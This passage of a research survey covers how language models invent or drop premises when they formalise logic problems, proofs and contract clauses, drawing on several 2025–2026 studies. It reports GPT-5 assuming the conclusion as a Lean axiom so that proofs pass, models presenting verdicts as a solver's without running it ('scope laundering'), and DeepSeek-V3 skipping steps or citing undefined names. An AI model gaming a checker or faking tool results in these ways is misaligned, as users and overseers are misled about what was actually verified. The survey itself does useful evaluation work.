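Repeating the 180 queries at several levels of reasoning effort, with GPT-5.4 giving its reason before its answer, would help separate these explanations. If it then answered "no", it had probably been committing to an answer too early. If it still wrote out the proof but answered "unknown", the problem would be overcaution. If its reason never mentioned the single spend, that would suggest omission.

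## Invented and missing axioms when models write formal proofs

A formal proof has to name every statement it uses, so it shows more clearly than an English explanation which premises a model relied on. But if the model also translates the premises from English into the formal language, it can get them wrong or add new ones. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solve 303 logic problems by writing proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The models rarely invented premises when they translated and proved in one pass. When the models had to finish the translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases, and more than half of these additions were the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

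### What Lean checks

Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. This is how a model might translate the question of whether Bob may open payroll:

```
axiom Person : Type
axiom bob : Person
axiom Trained : Person → Prop
axiom Verified : Person → Prop
axiom MayOpen : Person → Prop

axiom F3 : Trained bob
axiom R1 : ∀ x, Trained x → Verified x → MayOpen x
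axiom h : MayOpen bob

theorem goal : MayOpen bob := h
```

The first five lines introduce the vocabulary, and F3 and R1 translate two of the stated premises. The axiom `h` is the conclusion, and the last line proves the conclusion by citing `h`. Lean accepts this proof because the theorem follows from the axioms. It can't check the axioms against the policy, which doesn't say that Bob may open payroll.

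Kim and colleagues call a proof valid if Lean's kernel accepts it, and a formalisation faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the English premises. Neither property guarantees the other. In ordinary mathematics, Lean users build on a shared library and a few standard axioms, so an extra axiom stands out. But a logic problem has its own vocabulary and facts, and the model has to declare all of them as axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but someone still has to compare them with the English premises.

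### Four kinds of unfaithful translation

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors into four categories.

| Category | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, entity or order of arguments | "If Q then P" for "if P then Q" |
| Fabrication | An axiom that no premise states, or the conclusion as an axiom | `h` in the code above |
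| Omission | A premise with no axiom, or a rule without its condition | "Everyone is Q" for "everyone who is P is Q" |
| Contradiction | Axioms that conflict with each other | P and not P |

The categories describe how the axioms differ from the English, which does not always match the effect on the proof. Leaving out a whole premise can only reduce what is provable, but leaving out a rule's condition makes the rule stronger. If R1 lost the condition that people must be verified, Bob could open payroll. The table lists that error as an omission, but it has the effect of a fabrication because the premises do not entail the stronger rule. Reversing a rule has both effects because it replaces the original rule with an unsupported one.

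Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" for unfaithful translations that allow a proof a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on this effect and does not require intent. A translation that omits a premise and leaves the conclusion unprovable is unfaithful but does not count as gaming.

### Translating and proving in one pass

The study used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 yes-or-no questions from Multi-LogiEval that needed three to five steps of reasoning. Each model worked through every problem three times in each condition. If Lean rejected the code, the model saw the error messages and could try again, with up to three attempts each time.

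Kim and colleagues used three prompts for the one-pass approach:

- The baseline prompt let the model decide between "true", "false" and "uncertain".
- The directed prompt told the model to prove a specified answer, or to report failure if it could not.
- The nudged prompt added that a "straightforward literal translation" might not be enough, and left out the example of reporting failure.

The directed and nudged prompts were each run twice on every problem, once for "true" and once for "false". If the premises are consistent and the translation is faithful, at most one of the two proofs can succeed.

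Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the code. With the baseline prompt, 94% to 98% of the models' definite answers were correct. When told to prove a specified answer, the models reported failure 40% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, the dataset and the direction.

The strictest test is the 69 FOLIO problems whose answer is "uncertain", because any definite proof there is wrong. In 414 attempts at these problems, GPT-5 produced 22 such proofs (5%) with the directed prompt and 36 (9%) with the nudged prompt. DeepSeek-R1's count rose only from 20 to 22. The hint in the nudged prompt probably had some effect on GPT-5, but the model still usually produced no definite proof.

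Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, examined 124 of the wrong definite answers and classified the translation as faithful in 95 and unfaithful in 29. Of the 29 unfaithful translations, 11 added common knowledge that the premises lacked, three added facts with no basis, and only two added the conclusion. Translations were unfaithful in 35% of the examined answers with the nudged prompt and 16% with the other two prompts.

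A valid proof from faithful axioms cannot reach a conclusion that the premises don't support, so each of the 95 "faithful" errors must come from a defective or ambiguous problem, or from something the judge missed. Defective or ambiguous problems account for some of them. In one FOLIO story, the premises say both that James works in the lab and that he does not, so every conclusion is provable. One Multi-LogiEval question is "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" A reader could take this as "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?" or as asking whether both things happened, and the two readings have different answers.

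Kim and colleagues found eight defective FOLIO problems by looking for cases where a model had proved both "true" and "false". Among the remaining FOLIO problems, GPT-5 proved both answers for four with the nudged prompt and for none with the directed prompt. DeepSeek-R1 did not prove both answers for any of them with either prompt.

### Translating first and proving later

In the two-stage condition, the model first translated the premises and the conclusion into Lean, using the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. In the second stage, it received this file and the original English and had to replace `sorry` with a proof. The prompt told it not to change the axioms or the theorem, but it still could, because it wrote out the whole file again. Kim and colleagues then compared the two versions.

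GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in one. Two of GPT-5's cases came from defective problems. Claude classified the other 105.

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises lack | 17 |
| A statement with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| A statement that makes the axioms contradictory | 12 |
| Another kind of error | 2 |
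| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. The 105 cases come from 88 problems, and on 73 of these GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not others. On those 73 problems, runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

The design also gave GPT-5 few alternatives. The theorem in the first stage always stated the conclusion, so if the conclusion was false or uncertain, a faithful translation could not be proved. The second prompt allowed the answer "uncertain", but it asked for a valid proof and its only example was a successful proof. The baseline prompt included an example of code with no theorem, followed by "Uncertain". Some of the difference between the one-pass and two-stage results may therefore come from the prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have induced some of the unfaithfulness,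 since GPT-5 could not send a translation back for revision in the second stage. In 26 cases GPT-5 instead changed the theorem to its negation or back, which broke the instruction but could be a legitimate way to show that a conclusion is false.

Separating the stages made the answers worse. On the "uncertain" FOLIO problems, GPT-5 gave a wrong definite answer with accepted code in 13 of 207 baseline attempts and 90 of 207 two-stage attempts. DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55. DeepSeek-R1 added no axioms on FOLIO in the second stage, and Kim and colleagues trace its errors to the first-stage translation.

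The translations also varied between runs. The premise that someone "either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 94% of FOLIO problems in the baseline condition, but on only 72% in the two-stage condition.

### The medals in Tokyo

Case 177 from FOLIO shows how differently the two models handled a gap in the premises. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the official answer is "true". Even if those games were held in Tokyo, a strict proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event, and the premises don't include one.

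GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place and the conclusion as a statement about an event. It could not derive one from the other, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom. In simplified form, its code was:

```
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
axiom extra : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := extra
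```

Lean accepted the code with the added axiom, but GPT-5's final answer was "Uncertain" because it acknowledged that the axiom was not legitimate. A program that recorded only whether the code compiled would miss that answer and wrongly count the conclusion as proved.

DeepSeek-R1 resolved the problem in the first stage by translating the premise as a statement about the event:

```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
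theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := usMedals
```

The premise and the conclusion are now the same statement, so the proof is trivial. DeepSeek-R1 had written in its trace that such a reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its answer, "true", matches the official one. Comparing the two stages reveals nothing because the second stage made no changes.

Kim and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's error as an omission, which may be too harsh, because most readers would take "won the most medals in Tokyo" to mean at the Tokyo games. The missing rule is also not true in general, since Tokyo has hosted the summer Olympics more than once. As with Harry and "Walden", the official answer depends on something readers supply themselves. But DeepSeek-R1's interpretation settles the whole question, so the Lean proof adds no evidence, although it appears to.

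### Claude as judge

The finding about GPT-5's added axioms doesn't depend much on Claude, because a program found the 107 cases by comparing files and Claude only labelled them. The finding that one-pass generation is mostly faithful depends more on Claude, because there is no earlier version to compare with, and checking answers doesn't catch an unfaithful translation that happens to produce a correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore had Claude check a sample of correct answers, and they warn that some unfaithful translations may have been missed.

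A manual check of 50 of Claude's judgements found that Claude had flagged some formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones and had missed six unfaithful translations. Since at most 50 of the translations were unfaithful, Claude missed at least 12% of the unfaithful ones. It also missed a substitution by DeepSeek-R1, which translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The trace described the reinterpretation and concluded "uncertain", but the final answer was "true". The correct answer was "false".

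Other studies suggest that model judges vary widely in accuracy. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) measured a model judge whose job includes catching added premises and rewritten statements. In a sample of mathematics, it detected 54% of meaning errors and wrongly flagged 17% of correct translations. In a sample of everyday inferences, the figures were 75% and 15%. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepted a Lean translation only if two judges from different model families agreed that it was faithful. This rule matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases and rarely let an unfaithful translation through. On 227 university-level statements, one system's code compiled for 87.2%, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Human review confirmed that most of that gap came from real errors. For two other models, however, only 4 of 54 rejections were due to translation errors, and most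 of the rest were the judges' mistakes.

### Translations that repair a bad argument

In mathematics, the theorem often has a fixed formal statement, and the rules forbid extra axioms. A model then cannot prove the conclusion by assuming it, but its formal proof may still fail to match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, GPT-6 Astra wrote a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean's acceptance of that proof establishes the theorem but does not show whether the argument the user wanted to check is valid.

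The same happens in research. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time comes with a version in Lean. In one lemma, the written paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses five. The Lean proof therefore does not check the paper's stronger estimate. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the estimate is wrong.

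*FaithformBench* (2026) calls it "silent correction" when an invalid step becomes a true statement in Lean, and "error induction" when a valid step becomes a false one. In *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system that checks students' proofs, experts judged the system unfaithful on 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A major cause was a loop that revised the code until Lean accepted it, which also removed the students' mistakes. GPT-5 also added most of its axioms when retrying after Lean had rejected a proof.

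Some bad translations can be detected because they cannot be proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A translation that omits the requirement that the set be non-empty is false, so no prover can prove it, and the failure signals a problem. Another translation swaps two quantifiers, so it states only that for every point there is one with a value at least as large, rather than that one point has the largest value. This is trivially true, since each point can serve as its own example, and a prover will prove it without revealing the error.

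### Proofs from premises the model cannot change

Another way to prevent invented axioms is to give the model formal premises and a language in which it cannot declare new ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models this way on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. Most of the tasks use NDL, a proof language simple enough to describe in a few pages of the prompt, and the rest use equations.

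The NDL checker keeps an assumption base, which contains the premises, the hypotheses currently in force and the results derived so far. A step may cite only formulas in this base. A hypothesis introduced with `assume` is in force only inside the braces that follow it.

GPT-5 broke this rule on a problem with these four premises, where the task was to derive A and C:

```
premise-1: (B <==> C) ==> (C & (B | ~A))
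premise-2: B ==> A
premise-3: A ==> ~(B ==> ~C)
premise-4: (A ==> B) & (~C | A)
```

The hard part is deriving A. If A were false, premise 2 would make B false and premise 4 would make C false. B and C would then be equivalent, so premise 1 would make C true, which is a contradiction. So A is true, and C follows from premise 3.

GPT-5 tried to get A from the second half of premise 4, "not C or A", by considering the two cases separately:

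```
left_case  := assume (~C) { claim on A };
right_case := assume A { claim on A };
```

The second line is fine, because A is the hypothesis. In the first line the hypothesis is "not C", and GPT-5 had not derived A. The checker stopped there and reported that A was not in the assumption base. GPT-5 made essentially the same mistake as in Case 177, using the statement it needed to prove as if it were already available.

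Lean, like NDL, would reject a proof that cited an undeclared axiom. But in ProofGrid the problem fixes the axioms, whereas in Kim and colleagues' study the model wrote them, so Lean checked proofs against axioms that could include the model's inventions. A program that rejected any change to the first-stage axioms would have counted GPT-5's 107 additions as failed proofs. It would still have accepted DeepSeek-R1's answer about the medals. ProofGrid has no comparable check for that kind of error, because its premises need no translation.

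### What the checker rejects

Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort failed proofs by the first error the checker cannot repair.

| First error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unreadable syntax | An English phrase in place of a logical symbol |
| Formula not in the assumption base | Citing A in order to prove A |
| Malformed use of a rule | Trying to get B from "not A or B" and "not A" |
| Malformed assumption | Assuming a name instead of a formula |
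| Wrong conclusion | A proof of something other than the goal |
| Undefined name | Citing `premise-1` in a problem without premises |

The second and last classes come closest to fabrication. They are somewhat broader than fabrication because the checker also rejects a formula that follows from the premises if the model has not derived it yet. Omission has no class of its own. A model that overlooks a premise may stop early, prove the wrong thing or invent a substitute, and the checker records only that outcome.

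Many errors are trivial, such as omitting a bracket or confusing the left half of a conjunction with the right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also ran a lenient checker that repairs these and stops only at serious errors. The table gives accuracy on three proof-writing tasks under the lenient checker, with the strict checker's result in brackets. The easy problems usually have three or fewer variables. In the circuit problems, the model must prove that some part of a faulty circuit is broken. The combinatorial problems include graph colouring and use a simpler version of NDL.

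| Model | Easy (400 problems) | Circuits (200) | Combinatorial (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% (92%) | 94% (44%) | 72% (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% (84%) | 87% (12%) | 53% (49%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% (93%) | 14% (10%) | 44% (41%) |
| GPT-5 | 92% (62%) | 41% (3%) | 37% (33%) |
| GPT-4o | 15% (10%) | 0% (0%) | 1% (1%) |

Stronger models made fewer errors, and the kinds of errors also changed. When models filled gaps in proofs, unreadable syntax was the most common first error for the weakest models and made up about 30% to 60% of first errors for the middle group. The best models failed mostly on logic. On the circuit problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never cited a formula outside the assumption base, but it did misapply rules. On the combinatorial problems, logical errors were the most common kind overall, though most of Grok-4's first errors were syntactic. Classifying proofs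 by their first error leaves out later mistakes. Of the first 30 GPT-5 proofs that failed on syntax in the combinatorial task, most also contained a later logical error.

Some models filled a gap by inventing a name for the missing argument. In one circuit problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it was omitting the detailed steps because of their length, then derived a contradiction from premise 11 and `derived_from_premises`, a name it had never defined. Half of its 200 circuit proofs contained words such as "skip", "omit" or "skeleton". OpenAI's o3 returned an empty proof for 20 of the problems, stating that it had not found a correct one. Like DeepSeek-V3, it also submitted incomplete proofs for others.

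Models may be more likely to fabricate when the request implies that a proof exists. An earlier version of the study, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025), used a formula about statements arranged in a ring. Under this formula, if agreement between any two neighbours would make all the statements true, then they are all true. The formula holds for a ring with an odd number of statements, because true and false cannot alternate all the way round and two neighbours must agree. It can fail for an even ring, where alternation is possible. Most of the reasoning models fabricated proofs when asked to prove it for even rings. The prompt in Kim and colleagues' one-pass tests always offered a way to report failure or uncertainty, and the models usually took it.

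The same problem occurs in research-level mathematics, where there is no automatic checker to catch it. In *IMProofBench* (2025), specialists graded proofs written in ordinary mathematical English and found that models often introduced unfounded assumptions or claimed false implications. Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 42% of its answers.

### Letting a solver do the reasoning

Proofs for the combinatorial problems would be too long if they spelled out every rule, so the simpler version of NDL has a single kind of step, in which the model writes that a formula follows from up to five others. The checker first catches invented premises by checking that all of these are in the assumption base. It then catches invalid inferences by using a satisfiability solver to test whether they entail the new formula. In one proof, GPT-5 derived A8 from "A8 or not A6" and "not A6". This inference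 is invalid because "not A6" makes "A8 or not A6" true even if A8 is false.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced the limit of five because OpenAI's models had written one-line proofs that cited every premise and left all the reasoning to the solver. Those proofs contained no fabrication or omission.

An accepted proof may not show how much of the argument the model worked out. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that two programs behave the same way but could leave parts of the argument as assumptions if a solver confirmed them. Two models, Sol and Luna, both passed 146 of the tasks. Assumptions covered 7% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 77% in Luna's.

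## Legal rules and the premises they leave unstated

Legal texts often depend on rules that readers supply for themselves, as the proof about the Tokyo medals did. For example, lawyers normally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal acts, even if the contract does not say so. A model that relies on this norm is fabricating under a strict definition, even though a lawyer who ignored the norm would be giving bad advice.

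### A clause about permitted purposes

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which someone promises to keep information confidential. One clause lets the recipient use the information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Does it follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement?

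In simplified notation, P is the clause, H is the hypothesis and A is an assumption that would connect them:

```
P:  for every use u,  Permitted(u) → DisclosurePurpose(u)
H:  for every use u,  Permitted(u) → StatedPurpose(u)
A:  for every use u,  DisclosurePurpose(u) → StatedPurpose(u)
```

P does not entail H. Suppose one company sends another its cost figures so that they can price a joint bid. They settle on this purpose by phone, and the agreement does not state it. Using the figures for the bid serves the purpose of the disclosure, so P is true and H is false. If the agreement does mention the bid, P and H can both be true. The clause leaves H open, so the correct label is "neutral". With A as an extra premise, H follows.

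Many lawyers would accept A, and another clause of the agreement might establish it by defining the purpose. But a model that answers "entailment" from this clause alone has used a premise it was not given.

### Relabelling real contracts

The study's examples come from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements, with labels by legally trained annotators. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 of these examples by strict logic as entailed, contradicted or neutral. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. They also took some of the neutral hypotheses and wrote variants that the contract clause entails or contradicts, which brought the total to 610 examples.

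Even strict labels require judgement. Two annotators agreed on 81% of examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral. In one example, the clause covers all information, however someone discloses or records it, and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include things said aloud. The official label is neutral, on the grounds that speech might not be a form of disclosure, though most English speakers would say that the meaning of "disclose" includes speech.

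The annotation guide is less strict about some other inferences. It says that "must disclose" entails "may disclose", but a solver can derive this only with an axiom that whatever is required is also permitted. So the strict labels also depend on some unstated premises that the researchers considered too obvious to count.

### Three methods

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of classifying a hypothesis:

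- The model reads the English and answers directly.
- The model translates the clause and the hypothesis into first-order logic, then gives the verdict itself.
- The model translates them, and the solver Z3 gives the verdict.

Z3 is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. When the code for Z3 failed to run, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to fix it. The last column shows how often the model still failed to produce a usable program.

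| Model | Direct answer | Model judges its formulas | Z3 judges the formulas | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, so Z3 was of little use with three of the five models. Translating into logic clearly helped Claude, but the other models gained little or did worse.

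When answering directly, all five models called neutral hypotheses entailed more often than the reverse. With Z3, the more common error was to call an entailed hypothesis neutral. GPT-4's errors on FOLIO had the same pattern.

As with Prover9, a wrong "entailment" or "contradiction" from Z3 must come from the translation or the label. The study reports overall error rates with Z3 of 25.5% for Claude, 39.7% for GPT-OSS, 51.7% for Qwen, 54.7% for DeepSeek and 63.2% for Llama. Its discussion describes Claude's 25.5% as faulty code, mostly values of the wrong type, but the figure is the share of verdicts that were wrong. The figure itself is uncertain, because Claude's errors in each direction add up to only 12.0%.

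Wang and colleagues argue that models beat Z3 on the same formulas by relying on unstated assumptions. But if a conclusion needs an unstated assumption, its strict label is neutral, so a model that relies on the assumption gets the answer wrong. More likely, the models could work out what their formulas meant despite faults such as two names for the same property, while Z3 applied them exactly as written. Programs that never ran also lowered Z3's scores.

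### Invented axioms, solvers that never ran and missed constraints

In one example, a clause required either party to return all materials on request, within a number of days left blank. The hypothesis was that the recipient may keep some confidential information afterwards. The translation added axioms about permissions, return obligations and duties that survive the end of the agreement, none of which had a basis in the clause.

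This was partly due to the prompt, which included an instruction to write out assumptions from the legal context as formulas. All five models labeled more neutral hypotheses as entailed when they answered directly under the translation prompt than when they were prompted with the annotation guide. Claude did so on 28.9% of examples with the translation prompt and 20.3% with the guide. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but a model instructed to add legal assumptions will do badly when scored against labels that exclude them.

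Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model presents a verdict as a solver's without running the solver. They count cases in which the model reported "entailment" or "contradiction" but Z3 returned "neutral" when they ran it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, whose rate was 28.6% when invalid programs were excluded. They print no individual case, but the clause about purposes can illustrate the error. A model might report that Z3 found P and the negation of H incompatible, and answer "entailment". If the model had run Z3, the solver would have found a situation like the phone call and returned "neutral".

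These are fabricated results, like the invented checks in satisfiability problems, but the rates are hard to interpret. The prompt asked models to produce a verdict by running the solver, but the study describes no tool for running it. Disagreeing with Z3 doesn't mean the model's answer was wrong, since all five models were more accurate than Z3 overall. The count would also miss fabricated verdicts that matched Z3's by chance or through good reasoning.

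The opposite error, "implicit constraint blindness", occurs when Z3 correctly finds an entailment or contradiction but the model overlooks a constraint in the formulas. Wang and colleagues say that models often miss a universal statement when the formula expresses it through "there exists". For example, a contract might say that there exists no copy the recipient may keep. This rules out keeping an electronic copy, but a model that missed this implication would answer "neutral". Such omissions were much rarer than scope laundering, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

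### Errors in answers about civil procedure

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) examines each step of models' answers, because a wrong verdict on a clause doesn't show where an argument failed. The models answered 175 multiple-choice questions from a US textbook on civil procedure, the rules for conducting lawsuits. Each question comes with a passage about the relevant law.

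Four students annotated the answers that Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo each gave to 30 questions. The first three rows show error counts for the 537 steps before the conclusions, and the other rows show error counts for the 120 conclusions.

| Error | Level | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the law, facts or question | Premise | 115 |
| Factual hallucination | Premise | 8 |
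| Irrelevant premise | Premise | 8 |
| Wrong conclusion from false premises | Conclusion | 59 |
| Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises | Conclusion | 11 |
| Right conclusion from false premises | Conclusion | 9 |
| Right conclusion, but misquoting the option | Conclusion | 3 |
| Right conclusion from incomplete premises | Conclusion | 1 |

Misinterpreted premises greatly outnumber invented facts, and GPT-4-turbo invented none. But "misinterpretation" includes both leaving out part of the passage and making unfounded assumptions about it, so the counts do not show whether omission or fabrication was more common.

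One wrong answer contains both a fabrication and an omission. Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year hairdressing course and may stay afterwards. Her legal home, or domicile, is the latest state where she has lived with the intention of remaining indefinitely, meaning without definite plans to leave, so the correct answer is Colorado. One model answered "Montana" because her six-month lease supposedly showed that she did not intend to stay. It omitted her open-ended plans and fabricated a rule that a short lease shows an intention to leave.

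When a model draws a wrong conclusion from incomplete premises, each of its steps may be correct, but it stops reasoning too soon. One question was whether a state's statute gave its court power over a defendant and whether the Constitution would allow the court to use such power. The model correctly found that the statute did not apply. It then chose an answer that included a second claim, that the Constitution would forbid the court from using such power, without having examined the Constitution.

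In another question, a California company sues a man named Pollux in state court for breach of contract. He responds that federal patent law prevents him from performing the contract, and moves the case to federal court. One model called both sides companies, a factual hallucination that doesn't affect the answer. It then concluded that he could not move the case because the plaintiff had filed it in state court. That reason would rule out every such move, since the procedure exists for cases filed in state courts.

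The model still chose the right option. The correct reason for choosing it is that the company's claim rests on state law, and a defence based on federal law does not turn it into a federal case. Mishra and colleagues designed their test to supply all the necessary legal rules, but the passage they print with this question omits the rule about federal defences. A model would have to add that rule from memory to justify the answer.

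### How well the automatic grader worked

To grade all 175 questions, Mishra and colleagues built an automatic grader from several GPT-4o prompts. Among the steps the students had annotated, it flagged 115 of the 132 flawed ones (87%). It also flagged 44 of the 405 sound ones, so 28% of the steps it flagged were sound. It flagged 76 of the 83 flawed conclusions (92%) but accepted only 28 of the 36 sound ones (78%).

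The study gives no separate detection rates for invented facts, misread premises or conclusions drawn from incomplete premises. An early version of the grader missed many invented facts, so the researchers had GPT-4o write questions about each step and answer them from the passage. The grader often confused the premise-level categories and could not detect correct conclusions drawn from incomplete premises at all. A version built on Gemini 1.5 Flash found 78% of the flawed steps in Mistral's answers but accepted only 21% of the sound ones.

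False alarms matter for the study's main result. GPT-4o, which only the automatic grader assessed, chose the right option 73.7% of the time but gave a right answer with no flawed steps only 44.5% of the time. Its answers averaged 5.6 steps. If the grader wrongly flags 11% of sound steps, independently of one another, only about half of flawless answers of that length would pass. The gap was also much smaller when students graded GPT-4-turbo. On their 30 questions, 60% of its answers were right and 50% were right with no flawed steps, compared with 72.5% and 41.7% when the automatic grader assessed all 175 questions.

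### Wrong rules and wrong facts

When a model writes a program from a statute, researchers can check separately whether it chose the right rule and whether it recorded the facts correctly. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEONTICBENCH* for problems about federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each of the 6,232 problems in the full set comes with the relevant rules, and models can answer directly or write Prolog.

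In one problem, Alice's husband died in 2016, and the task is to calculate her 2017 tax. She qualifies for the surviving-spouse tax rates because she lives with her dependent son. A program that applied the rates for single people would be using the wrong rule. If it had the right rules but did not record that her son is a dependent, it would have the wrong facts and would not apply the surviving-spouse rates.

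The table covers difficult problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In each cell, the first figure is for prompts with worked examples and the second for prompts without them.

| Domain | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Arithmetic or threshold | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 31% / 35% | 42% / 52% | 22% / 13% | 6% / 0% |
| True-or-false tax claims | 55% / 47% | 45% / 42% | 0% / 12% | 0% / 0% |
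| Airline fees | 0% / 12% | 0% / 6% | 100% / 75% | 0% / 7% |
| Housing law | 96.8% / 93.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 3.2% / 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6% / 77.3% | 11.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 42.3% / 22.7% |

The differences between domains partly reflect what the problems contain. Housing problems consist of a question, a state and some statutes, without a story about a particular tenant, so a model has few facts to get wrong. In tax problems, a model has to record family relationships, dates and payments. The percentages may also rest on very few cases. The difficult set contains only 28 immigration problems, and Dou and colleagues do not say how many of these all three models failed.

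The researchers identified the errors by comparing the models' programs with reference programs, which can also contain invented rules. They generated the reference programs with o3 and kept those that ran and gave the official answer, but people checked only a sample. In one immigration appeal, someone who had posted a bond argued that a defective hearing notice excused a failure to produce the person concerned. The reference program includes a rule that such a defect is no excuse, but the legal excerpt printed with the case doesn't. The rule may be good law, but a model that omitted it because the excerpt didn't support it would produce a program that differs from the reference.

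Whether Prolog helped depended on the domain. On difficult airline problems, o3 scored 90.8% with Prolog and worked examples and 37.8% when it answered directly. On true-or-false tax claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1, which gives both answers equal weight, was 28.7 with Prolog and worked examples and 70.0 with direct answers. This comparison is unfair to Prolog because Dou and colleagues selected difficult problems from those that at least one of six Prolog attempts had failed. Models may also have memorized tax problems from their training data, and Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found in a study of tax law that such contamination can inflate scores.

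### When "neutral" is the right answer

Prolog has no "neutral" verdict. In the immigration programs, if Prolog cannot prove that an appeal meets the conditions, it prints "Dismissed", whether the law requires that result or the translator forgot a premise. Z3 can return "neutral" when the formulas neither prove nor disprove a conclusion, but many of its neutral verdicts in *Know Your Limits* were wrong. With Claude's translations, Z3 wrongly returned "neutral" for 7.2% of all examples. Since 48% of examples were truly neutral and Z3 gave the wrong verdict on some of those, at least 14% of its neutral verdicts were wrong. For DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives at least 38%.

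When the verdict is neutral, the formulas for the clause can be true while the hypothesis is false. Z3 can usually display a situation where this happens, and a user can often find the reason for the verdict by looking at this counterexample. If the clause allows the situation, as with the purpose agreed by phone, "neutral" is right. If the words rule it out, as with a company that must disclose something but is not allowed to, the translation has left out part of what the words mean, and the verdict should change.

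The disputed cases are those that the words allow but a lawyer would exclude, such as a contractual duty to do something illegal. "Neutral" is then correct about the text but wrong about the parties' legal position. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, say that the original ContractNLI labels they changed "are not errors", because lawyers may reasonably use background knowledge. Chan and colleagues objected similarly to strict logic in the puzzle about Anne and Stockholm.

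Wang and Gilpin propose using a neutral verdict to ask a lawyer a specific question. The system would find the smallest set of extra axioms that would settle the hypothesis, then ask whether contract law or the context supplies them. For the clause about purposes, it could ask whether the disclosure is for a purpose the agreement states. The hypothesis follows if the lawyer says yes and otherwise stays open.

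This would make the assumption visible, but choosing the smallest one does not guarantee a useful question. The shortest axiom that settles a hypothesis is often the hypothesis itself, which GPT-5 added as an axiom 59 times in its Lean proofs. Asking a lawyer whether to assume the conclusion would save little work, so the system also needs a source of more informative candidate axioms.

The proposal also does nothing about axioms that a model has already invented. If the translation contains one that settles the question, Z3 will answer "entailment" or "contradiction", and nothing will prompt the system to consult a lawyer. With Z3, neutral examples that wrongly received one of these answers made up 4.6% of all examples for Claude and 14.9% for Qwen.

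## Prompts, training and checks that reduce either failure

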